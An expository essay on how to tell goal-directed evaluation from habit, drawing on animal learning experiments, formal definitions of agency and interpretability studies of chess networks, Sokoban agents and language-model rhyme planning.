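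*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds the phrase "world model" surprisingly ambiguous, since people use it for predictive models, video generators, learned simulators and other things. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate, for each state and action, of the probability of each next state.

Their agent receives a goal from outside, sees the whole state and always chooses the same action in the same circumstances. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. A goal may consist of up to n subgoals in order, or offer a choice between such sequences. The agent's *failure rate* δ says how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at every goal at least 90% as often. If P is the true probability of some transition, then the agent's choices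 determine an estimate of P whose error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 if n is 101 and 0.0075 if n is 10,001. Even for an agent with δ = 0.9, the error is at most about 0.022 if n is 10,001.

The proof extracts the estimate by offering the agent choices. For example, a robot might have a button that opens a door 70% of the time. An experimenter asks it either to step left and then get at most k openings in 100 presses, or to step right and then get more than k. A capable robot picks the more likely outcome, so it steps right for low values of k and left for high ones, switching at about k = 70. The experimenter can then infer a probability of about 0.7 without examining the robot's internals. The proof needs only n such goals for each transition it estimates.

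Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, act partly at random, or are less general.

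The result does not apply to agents that only have to achieve a goal with their next action. Such an agent's choices can show that one action makes an outcome more likely than another, but they put no limits on how likely the outcome is. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract even a rough model from these choices.

None of this shows that the agent uses a model. The extraction procedure needs only the policy, so it works equally well on a complete table. On the grid, where every action has only one possible result, P is always 0 or 1 and the permitted error is zero. A table that covered goals with two or more subgoals would therefore determine the map exactly. A reader could work out where the wall is even from the 462 entries, because three squares have no entries and the routes go round them. But no part of the table predicts where a move leads. Richens and colleagues state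 that they have proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for instance in planning.

Richens and colleagues therefore use "contain" in a sense that is weaker than an evaluation definition needs, but stronger than some others. According to a well-known theorem of 1970, anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. They object that a policy which always takes the same action could count as a model in that sense, whereas their own procedure has to recover true facts about the environment.

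A table of responses for visiting any ten squares in order would need about 22^11, or 6 × 10^14, entries, unless it handled the squares one at a time. An agent that achieves a very wide range of goals must therefore store its knowledge of the environment compactly. It could still do so without being a planner, for example by using a network that goes straight from a situation and a goal to an action, as some chess networks do.

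We can test whether an agent uses its model by changing the model and seeing what else changes. Deleting the wall square (3,3) from the planner's map alters every route that should now go through the gap. In the table, changing one entry doesn't affect the others, and accounting for the missing wall would require rewriting at least 20 of the 462 entries and adding 44 for the newly open square.

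## Tests that separate evaluation from habit

An engineer can delete a wall from a planner's map and see which routes change. An experimenter can't edit a rat's map, if it has one, but can change the rat's world, let the rat discover the change, and watch what it does next. One useful kind of change alters the value of an action's outcome, for example by making a food unpleasant. Another alters what the action does, for example by disconnecting a lever from the food supply.

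The first few responses after the change are the ones that count. A rat that keeps pressing the lever and keeps getting unpleasant food will eventually stop even if it predicts nothing, because each bad meal weakens the response. Experimenters therefore try to test the rat before new rewards or disappointments can retrain it. In that short period, we would expect the following:

| System | If the outcome's value changes | If the action's effect changes |
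|---|---|---|
| Planner that has learned of the change | Acts differently | Acts differently |
| Thermostat | Acts differently | Carries on as before |
| Table of 462 moves for the 5×5 grid | Acts differently | Carries on as before |
| Habit | Carries on as before | Carries on as before |

A thermostat's goal is the setting on its dial. If the dial is turned from 20 degrees to 15 in a room at 18, the heating goes off at once. The table also gives a different move as soon as it receives a different goal, and neither system predicts anything. A change in value can therefore reveal a habit, but only a change in an action's effect can distinguish evaluation from feedback or a stored list.

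### Tolman's mazes

The psychologist Edward Tolman thought that a rat in a maze learns the layout and not just a chain of turns. He called this knowledge a *cognitive map*. In 1930, he and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze of fourteen junctions, each with a dead end. One group found food at the end every day, and a second group never did. A third group found food only from the eleventh day on. The rats that always got food made steadily fewer errors, while the unfed groups improved only a little over the first ten days. But on the twelfth day, after finding food once, the third group made about as few errors as the group that had always been fed. This is *latent learning*, which does not show in an animal's behavior until the animal has a use for it.

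The experiment does not completely exclude retraining, because the meal was itself a reward. A rat can't leave a junction until it takes the right turn, so its last choice at each of the fourteen junctions on day eleven was correct. If one meal strengthened all those choices, the rat would improve sharply without a map. But the rats fed from the start needed many meals to improve as much, so the third group must have learned something during its ten days without food.

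In another experiment, Tolman and Honzik gave rats three paths to food. The shortest and middle paths joined before reaching the food, and the longest stayed separate. When a block closed the shortest path near its start, the rats learned to back out and take the middle one. The experimenters then moved the block to the stretch that these two paths shared. A rat with an ordered list of habits should have backed out and tried the middle path next. Most rats instead went straight to the longest path, the only one still open.

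A follower of Hull could answer that the failure weakened every response connected with the shared stretch, including the middle path. But the rat could use this at the choice point only if something in it linked the middle path to a stretch further on, and such a link is already a small world model. A bigger problem is that later repeats of the experiment gave mixed results.

Tolman's followers also tried moving the starting point. Rats that had learned to turn right to reach food now set out from a point where a right turn led somewhere else, and they still went to the food. This is evidence against a habit of turning right, but a rat could also pass the test by using feedback to steer toward a landmark near the food.

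### Devaluing a food

In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to change the value of an outcome without rewarding or punishing the action. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind free. With no lever available, they let some rats eat the pellets they had worked for, then injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill. They repeated this until the rats refused those pellets. Other rats got the same treatment with the free pellets. Finally, the rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced food.

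Rats that had learned to dislike a food they earned by pressing a lever pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike a food they got for free. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone does not explain the difference. No rat had earned the food by pressing since learning to dislike it, so getting a bad result from pressing could not have weakened the response. The rats must have learned separately that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad, then combined the two.

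Rats that have turned against a food might press its lever less because the lever reminds them of the food and has itself become unpleasant. Dickinson and colleagues addressed this possibility in 1996 with a single pole that rats could push one way for one food and the other way for another. After the rats turned against one of the foods, they pushed the pole less in the direction that delivered it. In another experiment, by Bernard Balleine and Dickinson, rats that had been made ill once pressed less only if they had since had a chance to taste the food again. Apparently a rat has to find out that it dislikes the food before the dislike can affect what it does to get it.

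Adams then varied the amount of training. Devaluing the food reduced pressing in rats that had earned 100 pellets, but made no detectable difference in rats that had earned 500, even though they still refused the food. Their pressing had become a habit in the strict sense of a response that doesn't depend on the current value of its outcome. Before the devaluation, the two groups' pressing would have looked much the same. With practice, the pianist's fingering may become a habit in the same way.

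Long training does not always produce habits. In 2010, Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson found that rats trained on two actions, each earning a different food, stayed sensitive to value after training that made a single action habitual. Rewards that depend on elapsed time produce habits sooner than rewards that depend on the number of presses. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to create habits in people through longer training. Practice alone is therefore not enough evidence that someone has stopped evaluating.

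A rat that passes the devaluation test has predicted an outcome and used its current value, which is most of the evaluation loop. But it may not have compared actions. It could predict that pressing will bring a nasty pellet and hold back without considering any other action. The pole gives better evidence of comparison because the rat has two pushes to choose from, but it might still reject one and make the other by default.

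### Breaking the link between action and outcome

A lever can lose its effect even though presses still bring food. Suppose that in any second in which a rat presses, food arrives with a probability of 0.05, and otherwise none comes. The *contingency* between pressing and food is the difference between the two probabilities:

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press) = 0.05 − 0 = 0.05

If the experimenter now also delivers food with a probability of 0.05 in each second without a press, ΔP falls to 0 and the rat gains nothing by pressing. But food still follows a press as often as before, so a habit that reward alone maintains should persist. Lynn Hammond ran this kind of experiment with thirsty rats and water in 1980, and the rats pressed less.

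A rat given free water might work less for it simply because it has drunk more or learned to wait by the spout. To control for this, experimenters have trained rats on two actions that each earn a different food, then given one of the foods free. The rats cut back mainly on the action that earns the free food, whereas being full or waiting at the tray would reduce both actions equally. They still favor the other action in a later test without any food, so the preference does not depend on what they are receiving at that moment.

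Berg's experiment with evenly rising attractant was a contingency test too, and the bacterium failed it by continuing to make longer runs.

### The two-step task

A rat's food can lose its value only once or twice before the experiment is over. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) extended the idea to a game in which values keep changing. Seventeen people played about 200 rounds each. In each round, a person chose between two Tibetan characters, A and B. A led to, say, a green screen 70% of the time and a yellow screen 30% of the time, and for B it was the other way round. Each screen offered two further options, each of which paid money with a probability that drifted slowly through the game.

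Suppose that someone chooses A, unusually lands on yellow, and wins. A habit makes A more likely next time, because A came before a reward. A planner works out the value of each character from the values of the screens:

value(A) = 0.7 × value(green) + 0.3 × value(yellow)

value(B) = 0.3 × value(green) + 0.7 × value(yellow)

If the win raises the value of yellow by 0.10, the value of A rises by 0.03 and that of B by 0.07. The planner becomes more likely to choose B, although it was A that led to the win. In all, there are four cases:

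| Previous round | Habit | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Tends to repeat | Tends to repeat |
| Usual screen, no win | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Rare screen, win | Tends to repeat | Tends to switch |
| Rare screen, no win | Tends to switch | Tends to repeat |

Daw and colleagues found both patterns. Winning made people more likely to repeat a choice, and this effect depended on whether the win had followed a rare screen. When estimated for each person separately, the effect of winning was reliable in 14 of the 17 people, and the effect that marks planning was reliable in 10. When the researchers fitted a model that combined a planner's values with a habit learner's, the median weight on the planner was 39%. They also scanned people's brains during the game, expecting activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds when rewards differ from expectations,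 to reflect only the habit learner's values. The activity reflected both sets of values, and the planner's values contributed more in people whose choices showed more planning. This makes it less likely that the brain runs two separate systems and combines their results only at the end.

An important weakness of the game is that a strategy without any planning can "masquerade" as planning under certain conditions, as Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed by simulation in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*. For example, someone who follows the rule "if the last win came on the yellow screen, choose B" switches to B after choosing A, landing on yellow and winning, just as a planner would. The person only has to remember where the last win came. Since B leads mostly to yellow for the whole game, they could learn the rule through ordinary reward.

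In the simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, planning does not earn more in Daw's task. Suppose the best option pays 60% of the time on one screen and 50% on the other. The better character then wins 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 57% of rounds and the worse one 53%, so choosing correctly earns one extra win in 25 rounds. This small difference gives people little incentive to plan, but it would also make the cleverer habit slow to learn from reward alone. Planning therefore seems the better explanation for Daw's players, who played 200 rounds. Animals that train for weeks have much more time to learn the habit.

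Later versions of the game try to exclude it. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes one in which the probabilities occasionally reverse, so that the character that mostly led to green now mostly leads to yellow. Following the rule about yellow then means choosing the wrong character, while a planner only has to relearn where each character leads. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* also uses reversals, but signals each one with an explicit cue. The cue helps the planner, but a habit can also form in response to it. With two cues and two screens, the habit would need only four rules. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* includes another version, in which planning earns more reward.

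Planning can also look like habit, a possibility that *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* raises in its title. Someone might plan by choosing a whole sequence, such as "A, then the left option". After a win, that person would repeat the sequence whichever screen had appeared, and so seem to act from habit.

Researchers still commonly report how much weight people give to planning. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a study of people with alcohol use disorder, gives an average of 0.63, compared with Daw's median of 0.39. The weight comes from a fitted equation and depends on the version of the game and on which habits the equation accounts for, so the difference doesn't show that people with drinking problems plan more.

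### The wasp that checks her burrow

The digger wasp is the standard example of an animal that only seems intelligent. She brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that he moved the cricket forty times and the wasp never dragged it straight in. Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter called such mindless repetition "sphexish", after the wasp's genus, *Sphex*.

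In *The Sphex Story* (2013), the philosopher Fred Keijzer reviewed the evidence and found that the results had been equivocal from the start. Fabre himself had tested wasps from another colony, which gave up the inspection after two or three rounds and dragged the cricket in. Later observers, the last in 1985, also found that wasps varied and that endless repetition was not the normal result. Writers in cognitive science kept repeating the first half of Fabre's report and left out the second.

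Even if every wasp repeated the inspection forty times, that would not rule out planning. Each time the cricket is moved, an inspection still shows whether the burrow is clear, and something might have got in while the wasp was fetching the cricket. If an inspection takes a few seconds and a spoiled burrow means losing an egg, a planner might inspect forty times too. Giving up after three rounds doesn't show planning either, since a response can weaken when it recurs often in a short time.

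A better test would make inspection useless, for instance by letting the wasp see into the burrow from outside, and check whether she skipped the inspection the first time. Her usual routine alone is compatible with either evaluation or habit.

### Can a goal explain any behaviour?

Each of these experiments depends on knowing what the animal wants and what it can do. With an unfamiliar machine, we may know neither. AI safety researchers have argued about this, largely in online forums, because they want to know whether advanced AI systems will pursue goals. Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour maximises some *utility function*, a function that gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. We can construct one by giving the history that actually occurred a 1 and every other history a 0, just as we can invent a distance for a stone after watching it roll.

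Some of the other researchers concluded that a goal has to be simple, or at least explain the behaviour better than a description of the mechanism does. Richard Ngo argued that we should define goals by the concepts inside a system instead of by states of the world, though nobody yet knows how to find those concepts reliably. More of the researchers agreed that a system with a goal should generalise. If we know the goal, we should be able to predict what the system does in new circumstances by asking what would best achieve it. They also mostly agreed that a system can pursue a goal without being good at it, just as a weak chess player wants to win as much as a strong one.

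The remaining disagreement resembles the one between evaluation definitions and other definitions. Some of these researchers require a goal-directed system to search through options internally. Those who follow Dennett do not require this, so they can include a thermostat. Many also expect a goal-directed system to consider distant consequences, because they worry about AI systems with long-term plans. Evaluation definitions do not require this, since a system can meet them by comparing actions one step ahead.

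### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the idea of a better explanation into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule from inputs to outputs and an *agent* by the goal it pursues. (Both are agents in the broader sense, but only the second has a goal.) If D is the probability that the device descriptions together give to the observed actions, and G the probability that the agent descriptions give to them, then by Bayes' rule

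P(agent | actions) = G / (G + D)

This assumes that both kinds of system were equally likely beforehand.

In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device description, the triangle's next move could depend only on its last move and on what was directly in front of it. There were four possible last moves and six kinds of square, which gives 24 situations and 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible rules. Under the agent description, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons and usually made the best move. The calculation gave some probability to occasional wrong moves under either description.

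When the triangle ran in circles, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 in favour of a device. The odds favoured an agent by about 940 to 1 when it went straight to a balloon, and by nearly 100,000 to 1 when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away. The inefficient route gave stronger evidence because that balloon was hard to reach, and a simple rule would have been unlikely to get there at all. A triangle that headed for one balloon and then turned toward another looked like an agent only if the agent description allowed the goal to change.

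The result depends on which rules and goals the observer considers and how probable the observer assumes each is beforehand. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition relative. They also discuss letting a device be any computer program. Because a planner is itself a program, the agent description could then be shorter than the device description by at most the planner's length. To limit this effect, they suggest also penalizing programs for computing time.

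### How well a goal predicts the actions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score instead of a choice between two categories. The score measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1.

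They predict the mouse's choice by giving each action a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the value of its result. The number β describes how reliably the mouse picks the better action. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the better one. They then choose the β that predicts the mouse best. Here that is ln 2, which gives the cheese side 2 / (2 + ½) = 80%. The score is the average logarithm of the predicted probabilities, minus the same average for random guessing:

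0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its behavior perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. A system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. Scores add up over a sequence of decisions, so a long task can provide more evidence than a short one.

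A system also scores lower for a goal that is easy to achieve. In a small grid with a cliff, an agent with the best possible policy scored 37.8 when the goal region had a length of 1 and 21.4 when it had a length of 2. More policies reach a larger region, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to.

The score depends on what we let the goal refer to. If a goal can refer to the system's own actions, every system without randomness gets the maximum score, which brings back Shah's problem. If we don't consider the goal the system is really pursuing, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a score as evidence about goal-directedness, and a low score doesn't prove that the system has no goal. Calculating the score also requires trying other policies in the same environment, which is easy in a simulation but often impossible elsewhere.

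### Systems that would adapt

Both of these calculations use only what a system does in its usual environment. The third formal test is closer to the experiments with rats. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. They contrast a firm that sets its price to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The firm would change its price if it knew that customers had come to care less about price, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. They think the calculation by Orseau and colleagues might count something like the rock as an agent because its behaviour is ideal by accident.

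The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. When it tries to go left or right, it slips and goes the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. Heading right gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and heading left with a probability of 0.30, so the mouse should head right. Heading left becomes the better choice if the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time, or if the ice gets so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time. If the mouse's policy changes accordingly, it is an agent by the paper's definition.

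A further experiment separates the goal from the means. The experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it only cared about its position because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such comparisons into a procedure and prove that, under five assumptions, it finds every decision and every goal in a system. They consider one assumption more restrictive than the rest because it excludes some cases they would like to cover, such as agents that share a goal. When a person and a robot helper have the same goal, the procedure wrongly identifies them as a single agent. Other assumptions are that agents choose the best policy after every change and that the experimenter can set every relationship in the system.

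### The thermostat and the table

If we apply the three tests to a thermostat and to the table of 462 moves, we get quite different answers:

| Test | Thermostat | Table of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Borderline | Probably an agent |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Maximum score | Same score as the planner |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent by itself | Not an agent by itself |

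Orseau and colleagues consider a thermostat borderline because "heat when it is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near this temperature". They also discuss a neural network that plays Go well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of numbers, while its goal is just to win. They do not discuss the grid, but similar reasoning applies, since listing 462 separate moves takes much longer than stating "take a shortest route to the goal". Their test therefore favours a goal-based description most strongly when the mechanism is complicated, whether or not the mechanism predicts anything.

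Suppose the thermostat can either heat or not heat, and one choice always brings the room closer to 20 degrees. On the score of MacDermott and colleagues, it gets 0.69 per decision, the maximum for a system with two options. If an electrician reversed the wiring so that every decision took the room further from 20 degrees, the thermostat would still score 0.69, like the mouse that runs away from cheese. On the grid, the planner and the table make the same six moves from (2,3) to (4,3), each chosen from five options. The first is one of two equally good moves and contributes ln 2.5. Each of the other five is the only best move and contributes ln 5. Both systems therefore score about 8.96. Their scores must be equal because the score depends only on the policy and the environment.

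Kenton and colleagues say the thermostat isn't an agent, because it carries on as before if someone turns the heater into a cooler. The table of 462 moves fails for the same reason, because it doesn't change when someone moves a wall.

The larger table, with its 5 billion entries for every possible layout, is harder to classify. Its moves change when a wall moves, because the layout is one of its inputs. If we describe the layout as an observation, the table's policy stays the same and it is not an agent, but if we describe the layout as part of how moves work, its choice at each square adapts and it is an agent. MacDermott and colleagues criticise Kenton's test because the same situation can be described either way and the definition doesn't determine which description is right.

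### Adaptation by training or evolution

The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent. Similarly, a trained AI policy that no longer learns is not usually an agent in their sense, but the policy and its training process together are. Wasps and natural selection together would also be an agent if wasps that wasted time on useless inspections left fewer descendants. The table of 462 moves counts as an agent together with the planner whose moves it records, but it would not if somebody had filled it in by rolling dice.

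This is reasonable if we want to know why a system does what it does, since much of a simple system's fit to its goal comes from whatever made it. But it doesn't show whether the system evaluates. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the mouse could find out about a change by experiencing many rounds, and they measure its policy after it has finished learning. This lets the mouse relearn from reward, which Adams and Dickinson took care to exclude. A mouse that learns only by reward would keep slipping on the new ice, get cheese more often when it happened to head left, and end up heading left. It would count as an agent even though it never predicted where a step would take it.

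A test for evaluation must therefore limit how long the adaptation can take and where it can come from. A new thermostat design takes months, and a new instinct takes many generations. A reward learner needs several trials, while an animal that predicts outcomes can change its behavior on the first. Even a first-trial change could come from a stored response that evolution or training had prepared, like the second reflex the headless frog might have had. The devalued-food experiment is good evidence against a stored response. Rats have evolved to avoid food that made them ill, but none of their ancestors had a lever, and in training, pressing it had only ever brought food they liked.

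## Trained neural networks under each definition

Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in a neural network until its outputs match examples or earn reward, so nobody writes the rules it follows. The trained network might evaluate progress toward a goal, or it might only have learned good responses, just as a rat pressing a lever might. But researchers can run a network twice on the same input and change a few numbers inside it the second time, which is close to editing the map in a rat's head.

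### Chess without search

Chess engines usually search through sequences of moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a neural network could play without searching. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, an engine that does search, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to reproduce these 15.3 billion estimates. In fast games, the network reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs.

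The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it had not simply stored the answers. AlphaZero, a chess program, solved 95.6% using search.

Playing without search is not the same as playing without comparison. The program around the network gives it the position together with each legal move in turn, then plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. This is the evaluation loop with a horizon of one move, except that the network goes straight from a move to an estimate without first producing the position that the move leads to. Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks, with 9 million adjustable numbers, in three versions:

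| What the network predicts | How the program chooses a move | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of winning after a given move | Takes the legal move with the highest chance | 83.3% |
| The chance of winning from a given position | Tries each legal move and takes the position that is worst for the opponent | 77.5% |
| The move Stockfish would play | Takes the most probable move | 65.7% |

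The first two versions satisfy an evaluation definition, while the third, at least from the outside, responds to a stimulus. The third scored lower than the first, but the first learned from nearly thirty times as many examples, so the gap does not show that comparing moves helps. When Ruoss and colleagues gave all three the same amount of data, the results largely confirmed that the extra data explained the first version's lead.

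The large network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. If one move led to checkmate in three and another to checkmate in five, it gave both a win chance of about 100% and chose between them more or less at random. The number of moves left to checkmate, which is a path distance, would have distinguished them. The network also had no memory of its last choice, so it could switch between winning plans until it drew. Ruoss and colleagues worked around the problem by letting Stockfish, a program that searches, choose the move whenever the top five moves all had a win chance above 99%.

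### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network that produces a move in a single pass might still look ahead during that pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines a network with a search program, but they studied only the network, which has a Lichess rating above 2600 without search. The network keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates all the lists in 15 successive layers.

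In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network considers the rook move before it chooses the knight move, information about the rook move may be stored in its numbers for h4. To test this, the researchers changed the position slightly, such as by adding or removing a piece, so that the best move was different. They ran the network on the changed position and saved its numbers. Then they ran it on the original position and, partway through, replaced the numbers for one square with the saved ones.

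Across about 22,500 puzzles, the square of the player's *next* move mattered far more than most other squares. Replacing the network's numbers for that square in the tenth layer reduced the odds of the correct first move by an average equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. For the most influential of the squares that should not matter, the average effect was equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%. The researchers also found a single number, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this number to zero had an effect equivalent to at least a fall from 50% to 18%.

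This is good evidence that the network predicts, since changing what it stores about a future move changes the move it makes now. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, and they note that they did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that Leela's network considers several sequences and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. That is closer to what an evaluation definition requires. An experiment showing that the network switches to another line when one is made to look worse would come closer still.

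### When the network overrides its own solution

A network can look ahead without the result deciding its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move Leela's chess network would have made if it had stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but no longer did by the final layer. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

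The look-ahead was working. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on 8,648 such puzzles, they again found that information about the later move was present and affected the odds of the correct first move. The network also has a separate output that estimates who will win, and in 97% of these puzzles that output rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move the network chose.

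The last layers seem to favour safe moves, whereas the solutions to these puzzles usually involve a sacrifice. To test this explanation, the researchers shifted the numbers in one late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong in this way. On a general set of puzzles, the changed network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

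Leela's network falls between an agent that evaluates and one that predicts an outcome but acts regardless. Its predictions decide the move in many positions, but a general preference for safety overrides them in others. Training on those other positions would not have taught this preference, because Leela's training method, which uses search to decide what the network should learn, would have put about 93% of the weight on the correct move. The preference presumably works well in ordinary games and carries over, like a habit, to positions where it does not.

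### A plan in a box-pushing puzzle

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so some pushes cannot be undone. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent that learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in world model or planning procedure.

The researchers found that the network nevertheless represents plans that predict the long-term effects of its actions. When they altered these plans, the agent's behaviour changed. The plans form in a way that resembles a search working forwards from the current state and backwards from the goal at the same time. The agent also did better when it had more time to compute before acting. Ginsberg proposed to define thinking by this ability, which appeared during training at about the same time as the plans.

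This is the strongest case here for evaluation inside a network that nobody designed to evaluate. The network forms a plan, the plan affects its behaviour, and it uses a procedure that looks like search. The case also shows that the kind of training does not determine the kind of mechanism. Learning from reward alone produced a network that plans, though it could have produced only habits, as in Hull's theory.

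### Planning a rhyme

A language model writing a rhyming couplet could pick each word of the second line without regard to the ending and look for a rhyme when it got there, or it could choose the rhyme first and write toward it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A pattern of activity for "rabbit" was present before the model wrote the first word of that second line. When the researchers suppressed the pattern, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they put in a pattern for "green", the line ended in "green".

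*What's the plan?* (2026) divides such planning into two parts. In *forward planning*, the model represents the final word, or its rhyme, ahead of time. In *backward planning*, this representation shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the ending. The paper finds evidence of implicit planning in 23 openly available models, and its observations about their mechanisms are similar to Anthropic's.

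Later studies suggest that the amount of planning differs between models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), researchers intervened at the end of a couplet's first line, strengthening the features for a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in the larger Qwen-3 models, which have 8 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers then removed the intervention and had the same models continue from the words leading up to the new rhyme. The models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so those words had done little to prepare for the new one. (This figure is somewhat too high, because the researchers used only couplets that the models had originally rhymed correctly.) The researchers conclude that these models plan forward, choosing a rhyme in advance, but do not strongly plan backward, choosing earlier words to lead up to it.

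In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared three families of models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, they could read the upcoming rhyme from the model's activity at the line break, and more easily in larger models. But when they replaced that activity with activity from another couplet, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme appreciably. The other models kept using the rhyme word in the first line until they produced the rhyme. This may be compatible with the steering results for Qwen-3, if the steering worked through the rhyme word rather than the line break.

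Ma and Rui's result illustrates a general limit of decoding. A researcher can find information about the future inside a network even if the network doesn't use it there, just as we could work out where the wall was from a table of 462 moves. To show that the network uses the information, researchers need to change it and observe the effect on the output.

In models where a planned rhyme affects the line, the network contains a target set before it acts. But it may not compare possible next words by how close each would bring the line to that target. The active rhyme might simply trigger a word that suits it, as one idea leads to another in Thorndike's account.

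### Do language models have goals?

The argument about language models is partly about what a goal is. In his 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton denied that predicting the next token is a goal, and there is a good reason to agree. Prediction error shaped the network during training, as reproductive success shaped the wasp. But the trained network need not represent accurate prediction as an aim or act to achieve it, just as the wasp need not want descendants.

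A language model in use may still have a goal. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) agree that prediction alone is not enough. They argue that acting for a goal requires ranking states as better or worse, which a purely predictive system does not do. But they think the ranking can come from outside the system, and mention training in which people judge a model's answers. They imagine a language model that works on the internet, can write and run programs, and has to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. A person sets this goal and carries out the model's requests, but all the ideas have to come from the model. It could try several ways to earn money, see which pays best and do more of that.

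Ma and Narayanan would count such an agent as intelligent even if it cared about nothing and only did as it was told. Sutton's objection to prediction as a goal does not apply here, because earning money is a state of the world that the agent can be closer to or further from. However, the example is a thought experiment about how the agent could succeed if someone built it well.

Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, recommends that people who want more human-like AI study how biological agents evolved. In his account, cooperation through language evolved last, whereas language models started from text that humans had already written. This difference is a reason to test whether the models have abilities that evolved earlier in animals, such as noticing that an action has failed. We can run such tests without settling what the models' history implies.

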